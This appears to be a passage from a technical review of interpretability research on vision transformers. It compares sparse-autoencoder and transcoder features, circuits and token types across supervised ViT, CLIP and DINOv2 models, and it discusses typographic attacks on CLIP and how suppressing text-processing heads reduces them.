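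Each of these circuits describes one image, and the researchers named the features themselves. Averaging over tokens also discards where each feature appears in the image. If the apple lay on a lawn, the "green" node would combine the apple's green with the grass's, and the circuit couldn't show which of them contributed to the apple feature. For the same reason, it can't show how the CLS token gathers information from the patches. Attention enters only through the gradients, so the circuit may show that "round shape" led to "round fruit" without showing which attention heads or MLP neurons were responsible.

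### Lines into curves

If m is a feature's activation, the method can explain that feature instead of a class. The team did this for feature 801 in layer 3 of the supervised ViT. This feature detects the upper half of a curve. Its circuit starts with colour-contrast features in layer 0, which combine into a line detector in layer 1. Line detectors feed a curve detector in layer 2, and curve and line detectors together produce feature 801.

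InceptionV1 builds curves through the same steps. The Circuits researchers found that its contrast detectors feed into line detectors, which feed into curve detectors. The two architectures therefore share these intermediate steps as well as curve features, which is stronger evidence for a shared hierarchy than similar features at each depth would be.

The evidence for InceptionV1 is more detailed, though. Its convolution weights are the same for every image, and they show that a curve detector needs lines at slightly different angles in neighbouring positions. The ViT circuit comes from gradients averaged over patches, so it shows which line features contributed but not where the lines were.

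Some ViT circuits have no counterpart in the InceptionV1 catalogue because they start from position features. In layer 3 of the supervised ViT, a feature for the left side of an object depends on a broad position detector in layer 1, which combines sharper position detectors from layer 0. The error node in layer 2 also contributes to the left-side feature, so part of that feature's input has no interpretation. In CLIP, a layer 4 feature for the background at the bottom of the picture combines a detector for that location with an object detector. Since an object feature contributes to a background feature in this case, the dependence doesn't always run from simple features to complex ones.

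### How much does the network simply carry forward?

The residual stream carries information forward, so the "green" feature at layer 5 of the Granny Smith circuit may be the "green" feature from layer 0, unchanged.

The Yonsei team tested this by comparing the features' directions with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. For every feature in the Granny Smith circuit, the most similar feature in the next layer's dictionary was also in the circuit. The strongest edges led to the most similar feature at seven of the ten steps between layers, so in most steps the main connection joins a feature to a near copy of itself.

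The three exceptions are the steps from layer 0 to 1, from 3 to 4 and from 8 to 9. In the step from layer 3 to 4, two features contribute about equally to a feature in layer 4. Their similarities to it are 0.44 and 0.48, and their combined direction has a similarity of 0.62, which the team takes as a sign that the network composed the new feature from both. But another single feature in layer 3 has a similarity of 0.68 to the same feature, so these similarities only modestly support composition. In the other two steps, the error node seems to have a large role. The Granny Smith feature appears in the step from layer 8 to 9, so the dictionaries leave part of the most interesting step unexplained.

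If this circuit is typical, a vision transformer keeps many features nearly unchanged for several layers and builds new ones at a few points. This would fit Järve and colleagues' finding that features are often detectable at several layers at once. The causality scores would then partly reflect features persisting, because removing "green" at layer 2 would weaken "green" at layer 3 even if the network built nothing from it. A cleaner test would keep a feature's earlier near copy, remove only the other earlier features in its circuit, and measure how much the feature weakens.

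### What each layer's MLP adds

A dictionary for one layer can't separate what that layer computed from what it received. The cross-layer transcoder comes closer, because it reconstructs only what each MLP adds to the residual stream. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* trains this kind of model on two CLIP encoders, with 32-pixel and 16-pixel patches. If z_i is the list of feature activations at layer i, the reconstruction of the MLP output at layer j is

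ŷ_j = z_0 W_0→j + z_1 W_1→j + … + z_j W_j→j

The matrix W_i→j turns the features of layer i into a contribution to layer j. The reconstruction ŷ is the sum of these contributions, so projecting a layer's contribution onto ŷ gives that layer's share. If ŷ is (4, 3) and layer 0 contributes (1, 0), the share of layer 0 is (1 × 4 + 0 × 3) / (4² + 3²) = 4/25, or 16%. The shares add up to 100%, and a layer has a negative share if its contribution points against ŷ.

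Across three datasets and three ways of enforcing sparsity, the transcoders explained between 85% and 95% of the variance in the MLP outputs, averaged over layers. In one test on the model with 32-pixel patches, they explained at least 96% in the first and last layers but about 86% around layers 7 to 9. The researchers then replaced the MLPs with the transcoders, left attention unchanged, and let the errors build up from layer to layer. The table gives the accuracy of the same CLIP model on 100 ImageNet classes, where the original scores 80.4%.

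| MLPs replaced | CLS token only | All tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 10 to 11 | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| Layers 7 to 11 | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| Layers 3 to 11 | 80.8% | 75.4% |
| Layers 0 to 11 | 80.9% | 68.9% |

The transcoders therefore substitute well in late layers but less well for patch tokens in early layers, where the low-level features are. With 16-pixel patches, replacing everything with the same kind of transcoder caused a smaller drop, from 84.3% to 80.9%.

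For patch tokens, each layer's own features explained most of its MLP output, and neighbouring layers contributed a little. For the CLS token, the shares were spread over many earlier layers. Patch features can still depend heavily on earlier ones, because the features of layer 8, for example, are computed from a residual stream that already contains the output of layers 0 to 7. The shares measure only direct contributions that bypass this route. A large share for a layer's own features means that its MLP computes something new from its input instead of passing old features on.

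Layer 0 is a partial exception because it kept a noticeable share at every depth, even for patch tokens. The researchers suggest that edges and textures may persist in the deeper layers, which would be another case of the network carrying features forward.

To check the shares, the researchers removed layers' contributions from the reconstruction of the last MLP's output. On the 100 ImageNet classes, removing the largest contribution lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the four largest gave 80.6%. They conclude that a few layers dominate the final representation. The results on the other datasets support this less well. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 61.3% with the full reconstruction to 59.7% with one layer removed and 60.0% with only four kept, and on COCO neither change had much effect. The test also alters only the last MLP, so the classifier can still use everything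 earlier layers wrote into the residual stream.

### From objects to abstract ideas

The hierarchy may continue beyond objects. CLIP recognises abstract ideas such as anger with above-chance accuracy, although its training captions contain far more concrete words than abstract ones. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* that the network reaches the abstract idea through concrete things that stand for it, such as fire for anger.

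They collected about 270,000 icons for 1,355 abstract concepts, since icons have little background to confuse the analysis. They trained a transcoder for each layer of CLIP and DINO encoders on ImageNet, and traced circuits back from the abstract concept's score. The weight of an edge is the earlier feature's activation times the later feature's response to it, much as in the Yonsei method. They then divide credit among the earlier features in proportion to these weights. If "angry" receives 6 from a fire feature and 2 from a face feature, the fire feature gets 75% of the credit, which is then divided among the features that activated it.

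Colours and simple shapes dominated the early layers, and object-like features came before the abstract concept. For icons that spell out the word, the network instead went from visual features to features for text. Ding and colleagues also intervened on the intermediate features and found that the abstract predictions depended on them, so their evidence does not rest only on tracing gradients.

Unlike in the Yonsei work, a language model, GPT-5-nano, listed the concrete things visible in each icon, and the researchers labeled each feature with the words that best predicted its activation. People who checked the lists found that, on average, 0.7 of the ten words named something not in the icon, compared with 8.4 for randomly assigned lists. Automatic labeling reduces the risk that annotators see the order they expect, but a feature can only get a label from the vocabulary for that concept.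 The transcoders also keep 1,024 features active at a time, eight times as many as the cross-layer transcoders above, which makes it harder to attribute a prediction to any one feature.

### Changing features at each depth

Gradients only estimate the effect of removing a feature, so some studies remove features and measure the result. In the supervised ViT's circuit for a freight car, the last layer's "freight car" feature depends on three features in layer 9, for wheels, containers and graffiti. Graffiti often appears on freight cars but doesn't define them. The Yonsei team removed the graffiti feature and one similarly misleading feature for each of six other classes, such as bird feeders for hummingbirds. The model got better at telling real members of a class from images with only the misleading cue. Its score on this task rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect,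 and overall accuracy barely changed (84.9% to 84.8%). This shows that the class prediction depends on the layer 9 features. All seven removed features were in the same layer, so the experiment doesn't compare depths.

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on the residual stream at every layer of a CLIP model with 32-pixel patches, and measured how precisely each feature controls the output. They set each feature to a very high activation throughout the image and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. A feature that moves all the probability to one word has a steerability of about 1, and one that spreads it evenly over n words has a steerability of about 1/n. One feature moved all the probability to "dragon", while another spread it over words related to helicopters.

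In the deeper layers, 10% to 15% of features had a steerability above 0.1. In a sample of 12,000 features from layer 11, the last layer, 1,322 exceeded 0.1, and about 100 of those controlled a single word almost perfectly. Neurons did so at a similar rate, but there are far fewer neurons than features. In samples of a quarter of the features and a quarter of the neurons, the features reached about 550 of the 5,000 words and the neurons about 50. Steerability is high in layer 11 partly because almost nothing comes between that layer and the output. An edge feature in layer 1 could be essential to the network without controlling any particular word.

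Removing unwanted attributes gives a more informative comparison. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to identify gender, and hair colour is a misleading cue. In Waterbirds, the task is to separate waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is misleading because the dataset's creators pasted birds onto photographs of land or water. For each layer, Joseph and colleagues found the features that were more active when the cue was present, set them to zero, and measured accuracy in the group with the worst results.

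They chose the features using two rules. The strict rule maximized both overall and worst-group accuracy on validation images. The relaxed rule allowed a loss of up to 4% in the other groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy with the best dictionary for each layer.

| Layer | CelebA, strict | CelebA, relaxed | Waterbirds, strict | Waterbirds, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 77.8% | 77.8% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
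| 0 | 79.4% | 81.7% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| 1 | 78.9% | 80.6% | 22.4% | 30.8% |
| 2 | 79.4% | 82.8% | 24.6% | 24.6% |
| 3 | 78.9% | 83.3% | 24.1% | 34.0% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 80.6% | 23.2% | 27.7% |
| 5 | 78.9% | 80.6% | 22.7% | 36.6% |
| 6 | 80.0% | 81.1% | 22.4% | 33.2% |
| 7 | 81.1% | 84.4% | 22.4% | 28.7% |
| 8 | 81.1% | 85.6% | 22.4% | 24.9% |
| 9 | 79.4% | 86.7% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| 10 | 80.0% | 83.9% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
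| 11 | 80.6% | 83.3% | 22.4% | 23.8% |

Joseph and colleagues summarise these results as showing the best separation in the middle layers. That holds for Waterbirds under the relaxed rule, where layers 3, 5 and 6 stand out, but under the strict rule the best layer for Waterbirds is layer 2. For CelebA, the best layers are 7 and 8 under the strict rule and layer 9 under the relaxed rule. Layer 9 is more than 80% of the way through the network.

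The strict CelebA results are also too close to rank the layers. All the percentages are multiples of 1/180, so the worst group probably contains 180 portraits. If so, the best improvement is six portraits, and layer 7 beats layer 4 by two portraits. Picking the best of up to five dictionaries at each layer adds to the uncertainty. The relaxed Waterbirds results are more reliable, since removing random features changed accuracy from 22.4% by less than a point. Even so, 36.6% is below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

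Joseph and colleagues suggest that a diffuse attribute such as a watery background is easiest to separate early, before the network mixes it with other information, while a local one such as blond hair is easiest to separate later. This fits an order in which scenery textures come before parts of people. But colour features are most common in early layers, so if the network identified blond hair by colour alone, removing the attribute early should work best. Removal works best later, which may mean that "blond hair" is a combined feature that the network can form only after it has detected both the colour and the hair. Two tasks are too few to establish this.

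Joseph and colleagues' third task concerns typographic attacks, in which someone writes a word such as "tiger" on an object and CLIP classifies the object as a tiger. They removed 495 of the 49,152 features, those most active on images with added text. This raised accuracy on three collections of such images from 54% to 79%, from 66% to 72% and from 63% to 67%, and lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. They removed features only at the last layer, so the result shows that text features there affect the output, but not at what depth the network first turns letter shapes into words.

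## Does the answer depend on which token is read?

A dictionary trained on patch tokens and one trained on the CLS token give different depth profiles of the same network. Patch tokens hold local content from the start, so their early layers have many features for colours, lines and positions. The CLS token starts with no information about the image, so its early layers have almost no features to label. Some apparent disagreements about early layers therefore come from reading different tokens.

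### How the CLS token fills up

The CLS token starts out the same for every image, so before the first layer a dictionary could reconstruct it perfectly using only the offset b, with no active features. The token gets information about the image only through attention. In the first layers, attention brings in mostly low-level content and blurs it by mixing many patches, since a corner in one patch out of 196 barely changes an average.

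Most vision transformers process [CLS] and patch tokens with the same weights, as *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) notes. The difference between them therefore comes from what each token contains when it enters a layer.

Olson and colleagues trained L1 dictionaries on DINOv2's CLS token and found little feature activity in early layers. They conclude that the early CLS token contains no information, and suggest that a dictionary's metrics can show whether a token holds anything meaningful. "No information" is probably too strong, because the token depends on the image after the first attention layer, and a sparsity penalty can suppress a small signal.

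The table below gives results for every layer from the dictionaries that Joseph and colleagues released for CLIP ViT-B/32. The first column gives the number of features active on the CLS token in dictionaries trained on all tokens. The other two give the share of a dictionary's 49,152 features that were ever active when it was trained on only one kind of token.

| Layer | Features active on the CLS token | Share used, CLS-only dictionary | Share used, patch-only dictionary |
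|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 4% | 100% |
| 1 | 27 | 3% | 45% |
| 2 | 10 | 3% | 98% |
| 3 | 78 | 4% | 100% |
| 4 | 157 | 16% | 100% |
| 5 | 229 | 17% | 100% |
| 6 | 321 | 29% | 100% |
| 7 | 494 | 52% | 100% |
| 8 | 791 | 82% | 92% |
| 9 | 1,053 | 94% | 85% |
| 10 | 1,010 | 100% | 100% |
| 11 | 1,189 | 100% | 56% |

In their work on steering, Joseph and colleagues place the change from a sparse to a rich CLS token around layers 6 and 7. The second column fits this, since the share of the dictionary in use roughly triples between layers 5 and 7. The first column looks more like a steady climb from layer 3 to layer 9. (The dip at layer 2 is probably an artefact, because that dictionary had a sparsity penalty five times as strong as its neighbours.)

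Joseph and colleagues also interpret the last column as a decline, with information moving from the patches into the CLS token. The evidence for this is weaker. Layer 1 uses less of its dictionary than layer 11 does, and layer 10's full use of its dictionary comes from a much stronger penalty. The number of features active on each patch also falls only from 989 in layer 0 to 829 in layer 11. Patches near the centre of the image have more active features than those at the edges, even in the final layer, so patch tokens still reflect their location there.

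The number of active features is a poor measure of information by itself. In layer 0, an average image activates 935 of the roughly 2,100 features that are ever active in the CLS-only dictionary. Using nearly half of them on each image is an inefficient way to encode an almost constant vector. DINO's CLS token already has 347 active features in layer 0 and 959 in layer 1. Either it gains information in much earlier layers than CLIP's, or DINO's dictionaries also use many features to encode a near-constant vector. The published counts can't distinguish between the two.

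### What each choice of token hides

The comparisons with the WordNet tree, the sorting test on CLIP ViT-L/14, and the study of how features move between layers during training all used the CLS token. They can't detect the corner, curve and position features of early layers, because those features are active on patches. They also can't show where in the image a feature applies.

A CLS-only profile can also look like a progression without being evidence for one. In DINOv2, it starts with almost no features and ends with features for whales and warships. This would happen if the patch tokens went from edges to objects, but also if they contained object features from the first layer and the CLS token only collected them in later layers.

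Patch-only dictionaries have the opposite limitation, since they leave out the CLS token, which usually feeds the classifier. Training on all tokens doesn't fully solve the problem. A DINOv2 ViT-B with registers (extra learned tokens that belong to no patch) has 261 tokens per image, and only one is the CLS token, so the reconstruction loss gives it little weight. For a dictionary trained on this model, *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports similar reconstruction error for all tokens except the CLS token, which has the highest.

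### One layer, two labels

Suppose a network has three neurons and cuts each photograph into four patches. At some layer, a patch of sand has the activation (10, 0, 0), water has (0, 10, 0) and clear sky has (0, 0, 10). For simplicity, suppose also that the CLS token's activation is the average of the four patch activations.

| Photograph | Patches | CLS token |
|---|---|---|
| Beach | sand, sand, water, sky | (5, 2.5, 2.5) |
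| Desert | sand, sand, sand, sky | (7.5, 0, 2.5) |

A dictionary trained on patch tokens needs three features, one for each neuron. The first is active on five of the eight patches above. In a larger collection, its top patches might also include gravel, concrete and brown sugar. An annotator would call the feature "grainy texture".

A TopK dictionary trained on the CLS tokens, with one active feature per token, does best with features for the directions that recur across whole photographs, roughly (0.82, 0.41, 0.41) for beaches and (0.95, 0, 0.32) for deserts. The beach photograph scores 6.1 on the beach feature and 5.5 on the desert feature, so only the beach feature stays active. The desert photograph scores 7.1 and 7.9, so only the desert feature stays active. The top images for these features would be beaches and deserts, and an annotator would label them scene features.

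Both labels are correct, and they describe the same layer. A third dictionary, trained on all tokens and allowed three active features per token, could reconstruct the beach's CLS token exactly as 5 units of grain, 2.5 of water and 2.5 of sky. It would have no scene feature, even though the CLS vector distinguishes beaches from deserts.

Besides averaging, a real network can use its MLPs to build a beach feature that isn't a sum of textures, and its attention can write that feature into patch tokens too. So a patch token may contain information about much more than its patch.

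### How local is a feature?

A feature whose top images all show dogs might respond to the whole animal or only to fur. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) describe this as a difference in "information scope", meaning how much of the image a feature draws on. They measure it by changing a patch's surroundings while keeping its pixels the same.

For CLIP ViT-B/16, a photograph is enlarged to 240 by 240 pixels and two 224-pixel squares are cut from it, one from the top left and one from the bottom right. The second is one patch lower and one patch further right, so the two crops share a 13 by 13 grid of identical patches. Each shared patch has a different position embedding and slightly different surroundings in the two crops. A feature that depends only on a patch's content should be active on the same shared patches in both.

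The Contextual Dependency Score (CDS) measures how far the activity moves:

CDS = (1 / (k × D)) × Σ EMD(M₁, M₂)

M₁ and M₂ are the feature's activation maps on the shared patches, each scaled to sum to 1. The earth mover's distance (EMD) is the smallest total distance the activation must move to turn one map into the other. The sum runs over the k = 5 images that activate the feature most, and D is the diagonal of the shared grid, here 13 × √2 = 18.4 patches.

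If a feature stays on the same patch of a dog's ear in both crops, the distance is 0. If all its activity moves to a patch 8 rows and 6 columns away, the distance is 10 and the score for that image is 10 / 18.4 = 0.54. If only half of the activity moves, the score is 0.27.

Ro and colleagues trained dictionaries on patch tokens from three CLIP encoders: ViT-B/16, ViT-L/14 and a version of ViT-L/14 that takes 336-pixel images. In each, most features had low scores, with smaller peaks at higher scores. They separated the main peak from the others at scores of 0.14, 0.20 and 0.13, respectively. The high-scoring "global" group made up 29%, 15% and 32% of the three dictionaries.

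Many of these global features are active on outlier tokens, a few patch tokens with unusually large vectors. Outliers usually appear in plain background areas, and earlier research found that they lose detail about their own patch and hold information about the whole image. In ViT-B/16, the global group had an average activation of 83 on outliers and 1.7 on other patches, while the local group averaged 10 on outliers and 32 on other patches.

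Removing the local group of features from ViT-B/16 cut a score for outlining objects from 25.9 to 11.7, while removing the global group left it almost unchanged at 26.0. However, the local group contains 2.4 times as many features, so one would expect removing it to do more damage.

Ro and colleagues tested each model at only one layer, so their results don't show how the score changes with depth. They used the final layer of CLIP and one late layer each of DINOv2, a supervised ViT (DeiT3) and another captioned-image model (SigLIP2). Those layers range from the ninth of 12 to the last, but comparing them wouldn't isolate the effect of depth, because the models differ too. One could compute the score at every layer, but it would class the early position detectors as local. A feature tied to one place on the grid moves one patch diagonally relative to the picture, which gives a score of 1/13,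 or 0.08.

Local features are not always low-level. Those that Ro and colleagues display respond consistently to particular objects or visual attributes, while the global ones are more diffuse and often harder to interpret. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) found features in DINOv2 that are specific to register tokens and capture lighting or motion blur across the whole scene. These features are global but don't describe an object or a type of scene. A rise in global features with depth would therefore be a different finding from a progression from edges to objects.

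### When the strongest patch is not the cause

Labels based on patches can be misleading for global features. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a CLIP feature called "Despair". In one image, its highest activation is on a patch of background floor, but the feature is active because of spilled pills and a frowning face, which the cropped patch doesn't show.

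Han and colleagues trace a feature's activation on one token back through the layers, dividing it among the inputs that produced it until every image patch has a share. The patches with the largest shares form the feature's effective receptive field. To test the method, they add patches to a blank image in order of importance and measure how quickly the feature's activation returns. Adding patches in order of their share restored it faster than adding them in order of the feature's own activation on them, even for local features, though the gain there was modest.

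Researchers trained a dictionary at each layer of a CLIP ViT-L/14 and checked the first 100 features by hand, counting those whose top patches didn't match their effective receptive fields. Below layer 9, such features were rare, and all were active only on the CLS token, which has no patch of its own. Their share rose sharply in later layers and peaked at about 14% in layer 22, where they included "knight in armour" and "three".

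With a sample of 100 features, the true figure at layer 22 could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 22%, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that the judgement is subjective. The first 100 features may also be broader than average, because the study used Matryoshka dictionaries, which train the earliest features to reconstruct the activation without the rest.

Still, the trend suggests that cropped patches are a reliable guide in early layers and a less reliable one in late layers. An annotator who sees crops of floor and wall would probably label a feature that represents a high-level idea as "background", "texture" or "uninterpretable". That would make late layers look less high-level than they are, so this problem can't explain why hand-labelled features become more high-level with depth, though it could hide part of the change. The Yonsei annotators also saw whole images and class labels,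 which should have prevented some of these mistakes.

The problem may be more serious in a study that compares tokens within a single layer. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained separate dictionaries at layer 8 of DINOv2-small, one on outlier tokens from the standard model and the other on register tokens from a version with registers. Gemma 3, a vision-language model, described each feature from the nine patches with the highest activations. It described the register features as high-level concepts and the outlier features as textures and backgrounds.

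Here, one layer really does seem to yield low-level or high-level labels depending on the token. But outlier tokens tend to sit on plain background whatever information they hold, so their cropped patches would show background regardless. Varma and colleagues also compared the features with concepts in CLIP and found that the concepts agreed with Gemma's labels, but they give no figure for the agreement. They didn't run the more direct test of tracing the features back to their causes, which Han and colleagues did.

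Varma and colleagues also removed features and measured how much the model's representation changed. Removing the five most active register features reduced the representation's similarity to the original by 48%, compared with 0.3% for outlier features. Removing the five least active register features reduced it by 47%. The change therefore seems to come from disturbing the registers at all, so it is weak evidence about whether their features represent high-level concepts.

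## Does CLIP's profile differ from that of models trained without text?

The supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2 have nearly the same architecture but different training, so comparing them can help separate the effects of the two. A progression that appears in all three can't depend on captions. Differences are harder to interpret, because the models also learned from different images. So far, the order of feature types looks much the same in all three, and the clearest differences are in what the features in late layers group together.

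### The same stages in all three models

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, the shares of hand-labelled feature categories look similar in the three models, and the paper doesn't describe any category as appearing earlier or later in CLIP. It shows examples of all nine interpretable categories from each model, so none of these categories is unique to one model. But it gives no percentages, so CLIP could still have somewhat more "Semantic" features in its late layers than DINOv2.

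The example circuits allow a rougher comparison by layer. The table gives a layer, counting from 0, where each kind of feature appears in one of the model's circuits.

| Kind of feature | Supervised ViT | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve built from lines | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Position combined with content | 3 (left side of an object) | 4 | 4 (background at the top and bottom) |
| Round shape | 6 | 5 | 5 |
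| Letters or digits | 3 (street sign) | 6 (clock) | 6 (logo and dial of a scale) |
| Object or large part | 8 (teapot handle) | 7 (ball) | 7 (goose's neck) |
| Feature close to the class itself | 9 (Granny Smith) | 9 (clock) | 10 (hare's face) |

Most rows differ by only one layer. The row for letters differs by three, but each circuit is for a different photograph and includes only the features that mattered most for its class. CLIP may have letter features in layer 3 that the circuit leaves out because they contributed little to recognising a clock.

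The three sets of dictionaries also share properties that don't depend on labels. In all of them, features that activate more often also tend to activate more strongly. In the middle layers, the features often fall into two groups, one active on many tokens and the other on few. The broad profile therefore seems to come from something the models share, such as the architecture, the statistics of photographs or the way researchers train dictionaries.

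### Brazil, Germany and car crashes

A "car" feature and an "accident" feature would both count as high-level, so two models can have similar category shares even if their features represent different things. Stevens and colleagues looked for such differences between CLIP and DINOv2. They trained a dictionary on each model's patch tokens at layer 11 of 12. They then selected patches in an image, found the features with the highest total activation on those patches, and examined other images that activated the same features.

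One CLIP feature was active on the city of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana Beach, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another was active on the Brandenburg Gate, the German national team's uniforms and Oktoberfest, but not on the Belgian flag. A third was active on symbols of the United States, including a portrait of George Washington, but not on a portrait of Louis XIV. An "accident" feature was active on photographs of car and plane crashes, cartoons of crashes and damaged metal.

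The researchers then searched DINOv2's dictionary for the closest matches. The best one for Brazil was active on the Brazilian images, but the ImageNet images that activated it most strongly showed lamps. The best one for accidents was active on only some of the examples, and its top ImageNet images didn't show crashes. DINOv2 had features for particular aspects of an accident, such as crumpled metal in photographs, but the researchers found none that covered both the photographs and the cartoons. In these examples, only CLIP groups a concept across photographs, drawings and symbols.

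The training objectives may explain this. If a photograph of a flag and one of a beach both have captions that mention Brazil, CLIP's training pulls them towards similar text vectors, although they look nothing alike. DINOv2 was trained without captions, so its objective doesn't directly pull the two photographs together.

DINOv2 also has high-level features at layer 11, including ones for sand, paintings, toilets, beds and cars. When Stevens and colleagues suppressed the car feature in every patch, a classifier that labels each patch no longer found cars in the scene. Suppressing the sand feature changed the predicted labels for sand to "earth, ground" and "water" and left those for the rest of the image almost unchanged. However, only CLIP's features at this layer seem to include concepts whose examples share a meaning but not an appearance.

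The evidence consists of a few examples. Stevens and colleagues started from CLIP features and looked for matches in DINOv2, so they would have missed concepts that DINOv2 groups together and CLIP splits. They also chose the sparsity penalty and learning rate by looking at the resulting features, and a different dictionary might have contained a better match. Even if a thorough search of the dictionary found no match, DINOv2 might still have the information, since several features together might identify Brazilian images. A stronger test would be to train a simple classifier on each model's activations to recognise Brazilian images, then test it on styles it hadn't seen.

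### Multimodal neurons

Researchers knew that CLIP groups things in this way before they applied dictionaries to it. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes a neuron that was active on photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. Other neurons responded to particular regions of the world or to emotions.

They studied mainly a convolutional version of CLIP, which helps separate the effects of architecture and training. If a convolutional CLIP and a transformer CLIP both group photographs with drawings, and a transformer trained without captions doesn't, the transformer architecture can't be the cause. The captions are the more likely explanation, though the images that came with them may also contribute.

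Dictionaries have since confirmed part of this account in vision transformers. The features for Brazil, Germany and the United States resemble the region neurons, and the accident feature covers both photographs and cartoons, as the Spider-Man neuron does. Fry's early "Italy" feature also supports the account, although its top images were a mixture. There is less evidence for the most striking property, a single unit that is active on both an object and its written name. Stevens and colleagues don't report such a feature, and the way CLIP's attention heads process text suggests the network handles written words and pictured objects separately at first.

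### Giving one network a new objective

CLIP and DINOv2 differ in training objective, training images and usually patch size. Fine-tuning a single network keeps the architecture and starting weights fixed. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained a TopK dictionary on CLIP's final image vector, then fine-tuned the image encoder to predict class labels and applied the original dictionary to the new vectors.

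They also measured centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same images relative to each other. A score of 1 means the arrangements are identical apart from rotation and uniform scaling.

| Version of CLIP | CKA with the original | FVU of the original dictionary | Original features preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.22 | 100% |
| Fine-tuned on labels | 0.40 | 1.28 | 19% |
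| Average of the original and fine-tuned weights | 0.83 | 0.65 | 43% |
| Fine-tuned with a penalty on changes to the image vector | 1.00 | 0.23 | 67% |

An FVU of 1.28 means that the dictionary's reconstruction was worse than always predicting zero. Rotating the vectors could cause this on its own, because the dictionary's directions would no longer fit, but a rotation would leave CKA at 1. CKA fell to 0.40, so the arrangement of the images relative to one another also changed.

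The 19% figure probably overstates how many concepts disappeared. With the penalty, CKA and FVU barely changed, yet only 67% of the features were preserved, possibly because a small shift is enough to swap features close to the top-k cutoff. The same effect could explain some of the loss after ordinary fine-tuning, and a feature may also survive in a direction that the old dictionary can't detect.

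Even so, the same network can end up with very different final features when its objective changes. Morelli and colleagues studied only the final representation, so their results don't show whether the early layers changed too.

### Which models have features for letters?

Training on captions most clearly affects a vision transformer's behavior when an image contains text. Typographic attacks work on CLIP because it connects written words with classes.

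Models can learn features for letters without captions, since all three models in the Yonsei study have them. The supervised ViT's circuit for a switch includes features for Roman numerals in layers 5 and 6. DINOv2's circuit for a weighing scale has a chain of features for the printed text from layer 1 to layer 5, then separate features for the logo and the numbers on the dial in layer 6. Its typewriter circuit includes features for the characters on the keys in layers 9 and 10. Recognising letters helps identify a keyboard or a scale even if the model doesn't represent what words mean.

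The models differ in how much the word itself affects the representation. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this while testing the clarity score, which is the average similarity between the images that activate a feature most, measured with the image vectors of a CLIP model. A feature for mallards has a high score because its images all show similar birds, while a feature for text has a low score because its images have little in common except the writing.

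Liu and colleagues used the score to rank attention heads by how much they process text, and compared that ranking with how much accuracy under attack improved when they suppressed each head. They then added words to the images used for scoring. When the words came from a set of only five, the correlation between the two rankings fell from 0.61 to 0.17 in ViT-B/16 and from 0.28 to 0.00 in the larger ViT-H/14. They explain that images with the same word are close together in CLIP's vector space, so a text feature looks like one for a coherent object. When they measured the similarity of the same images with DINOv2 instead, the correlation rose from 0.52 to 0.59 and from 0.21 to 0.28. A shared word therefore increases the similarity of two unrelated photographs much more in CLIP than in DINOv2.

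### Finding CLIP's text heads

Liu and colleagues also tried to find where CLIP processes text. They trained dictionaries on the last 20% of layers in five CLIP models, from ViT-B/16 with 12 layers to ViT-bigG/14 with 48. In ViT-B/16, that is the last two layers. Each dictionary is a transcoder that reconstructs what an attention step adds to the residual stream. Every attention head has its own encoder, so each feature belongs to a single head.

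Besides the clarity score, they used a text attribution score. They added a strip of text to one side of each image, so they knew which patches contained writing. For each token j they computed

attribution of token j = a_j × (g_j − b)

Here a_j is the head's attention weight on token j, g_j is how well the token's content matches the feature, and b is the attention-weighted average match. A positive attribution means that more attention to the token would raise the feature's activation. The score is the average positive attribution of the text patches, divided by the sum of that average and the same average for the other patches.

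Suppose a head puts weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on the CLS token, a text patch and a dog patch, and their matches with a feature are 0, 4 and 3. The weighted average of the matches, b, is 2.9. The text patch's attribution is 0.5 × (4 − 2.9) = 0.55 and the dog patch's is 0.3 × (3 − 2.9) = 0.03. The score is 0.55 / 0.58, or 0.95, so this feature depends mostly on text.

In layer 10 of ViT-B/16 (counting from 0), one feature in head 7 had a text attribution of 0.92 and a clarity of 0.23. Its top images included unrelated scenes with writing in them. A feature in head 4 of the same layer had a text attribution of 0.07 and a clarity of 0.70. Liu and colleagues picked these examples from the extremes and left heads with intermediate scores unassigned.

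To test whether the text heads cause the errors, the researchers made the CLS token attend only to itself in those heads, so that it received no information from the patches through them. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five models. RTA-100, Disentangling and PAINT are existing collections of images with misleading text, and the last column gives results for 5,000 images to which the researchers added text with an image-editing model.

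| | Ordinary photographs | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Text heads chosen by clarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Text heads chosen by text attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |

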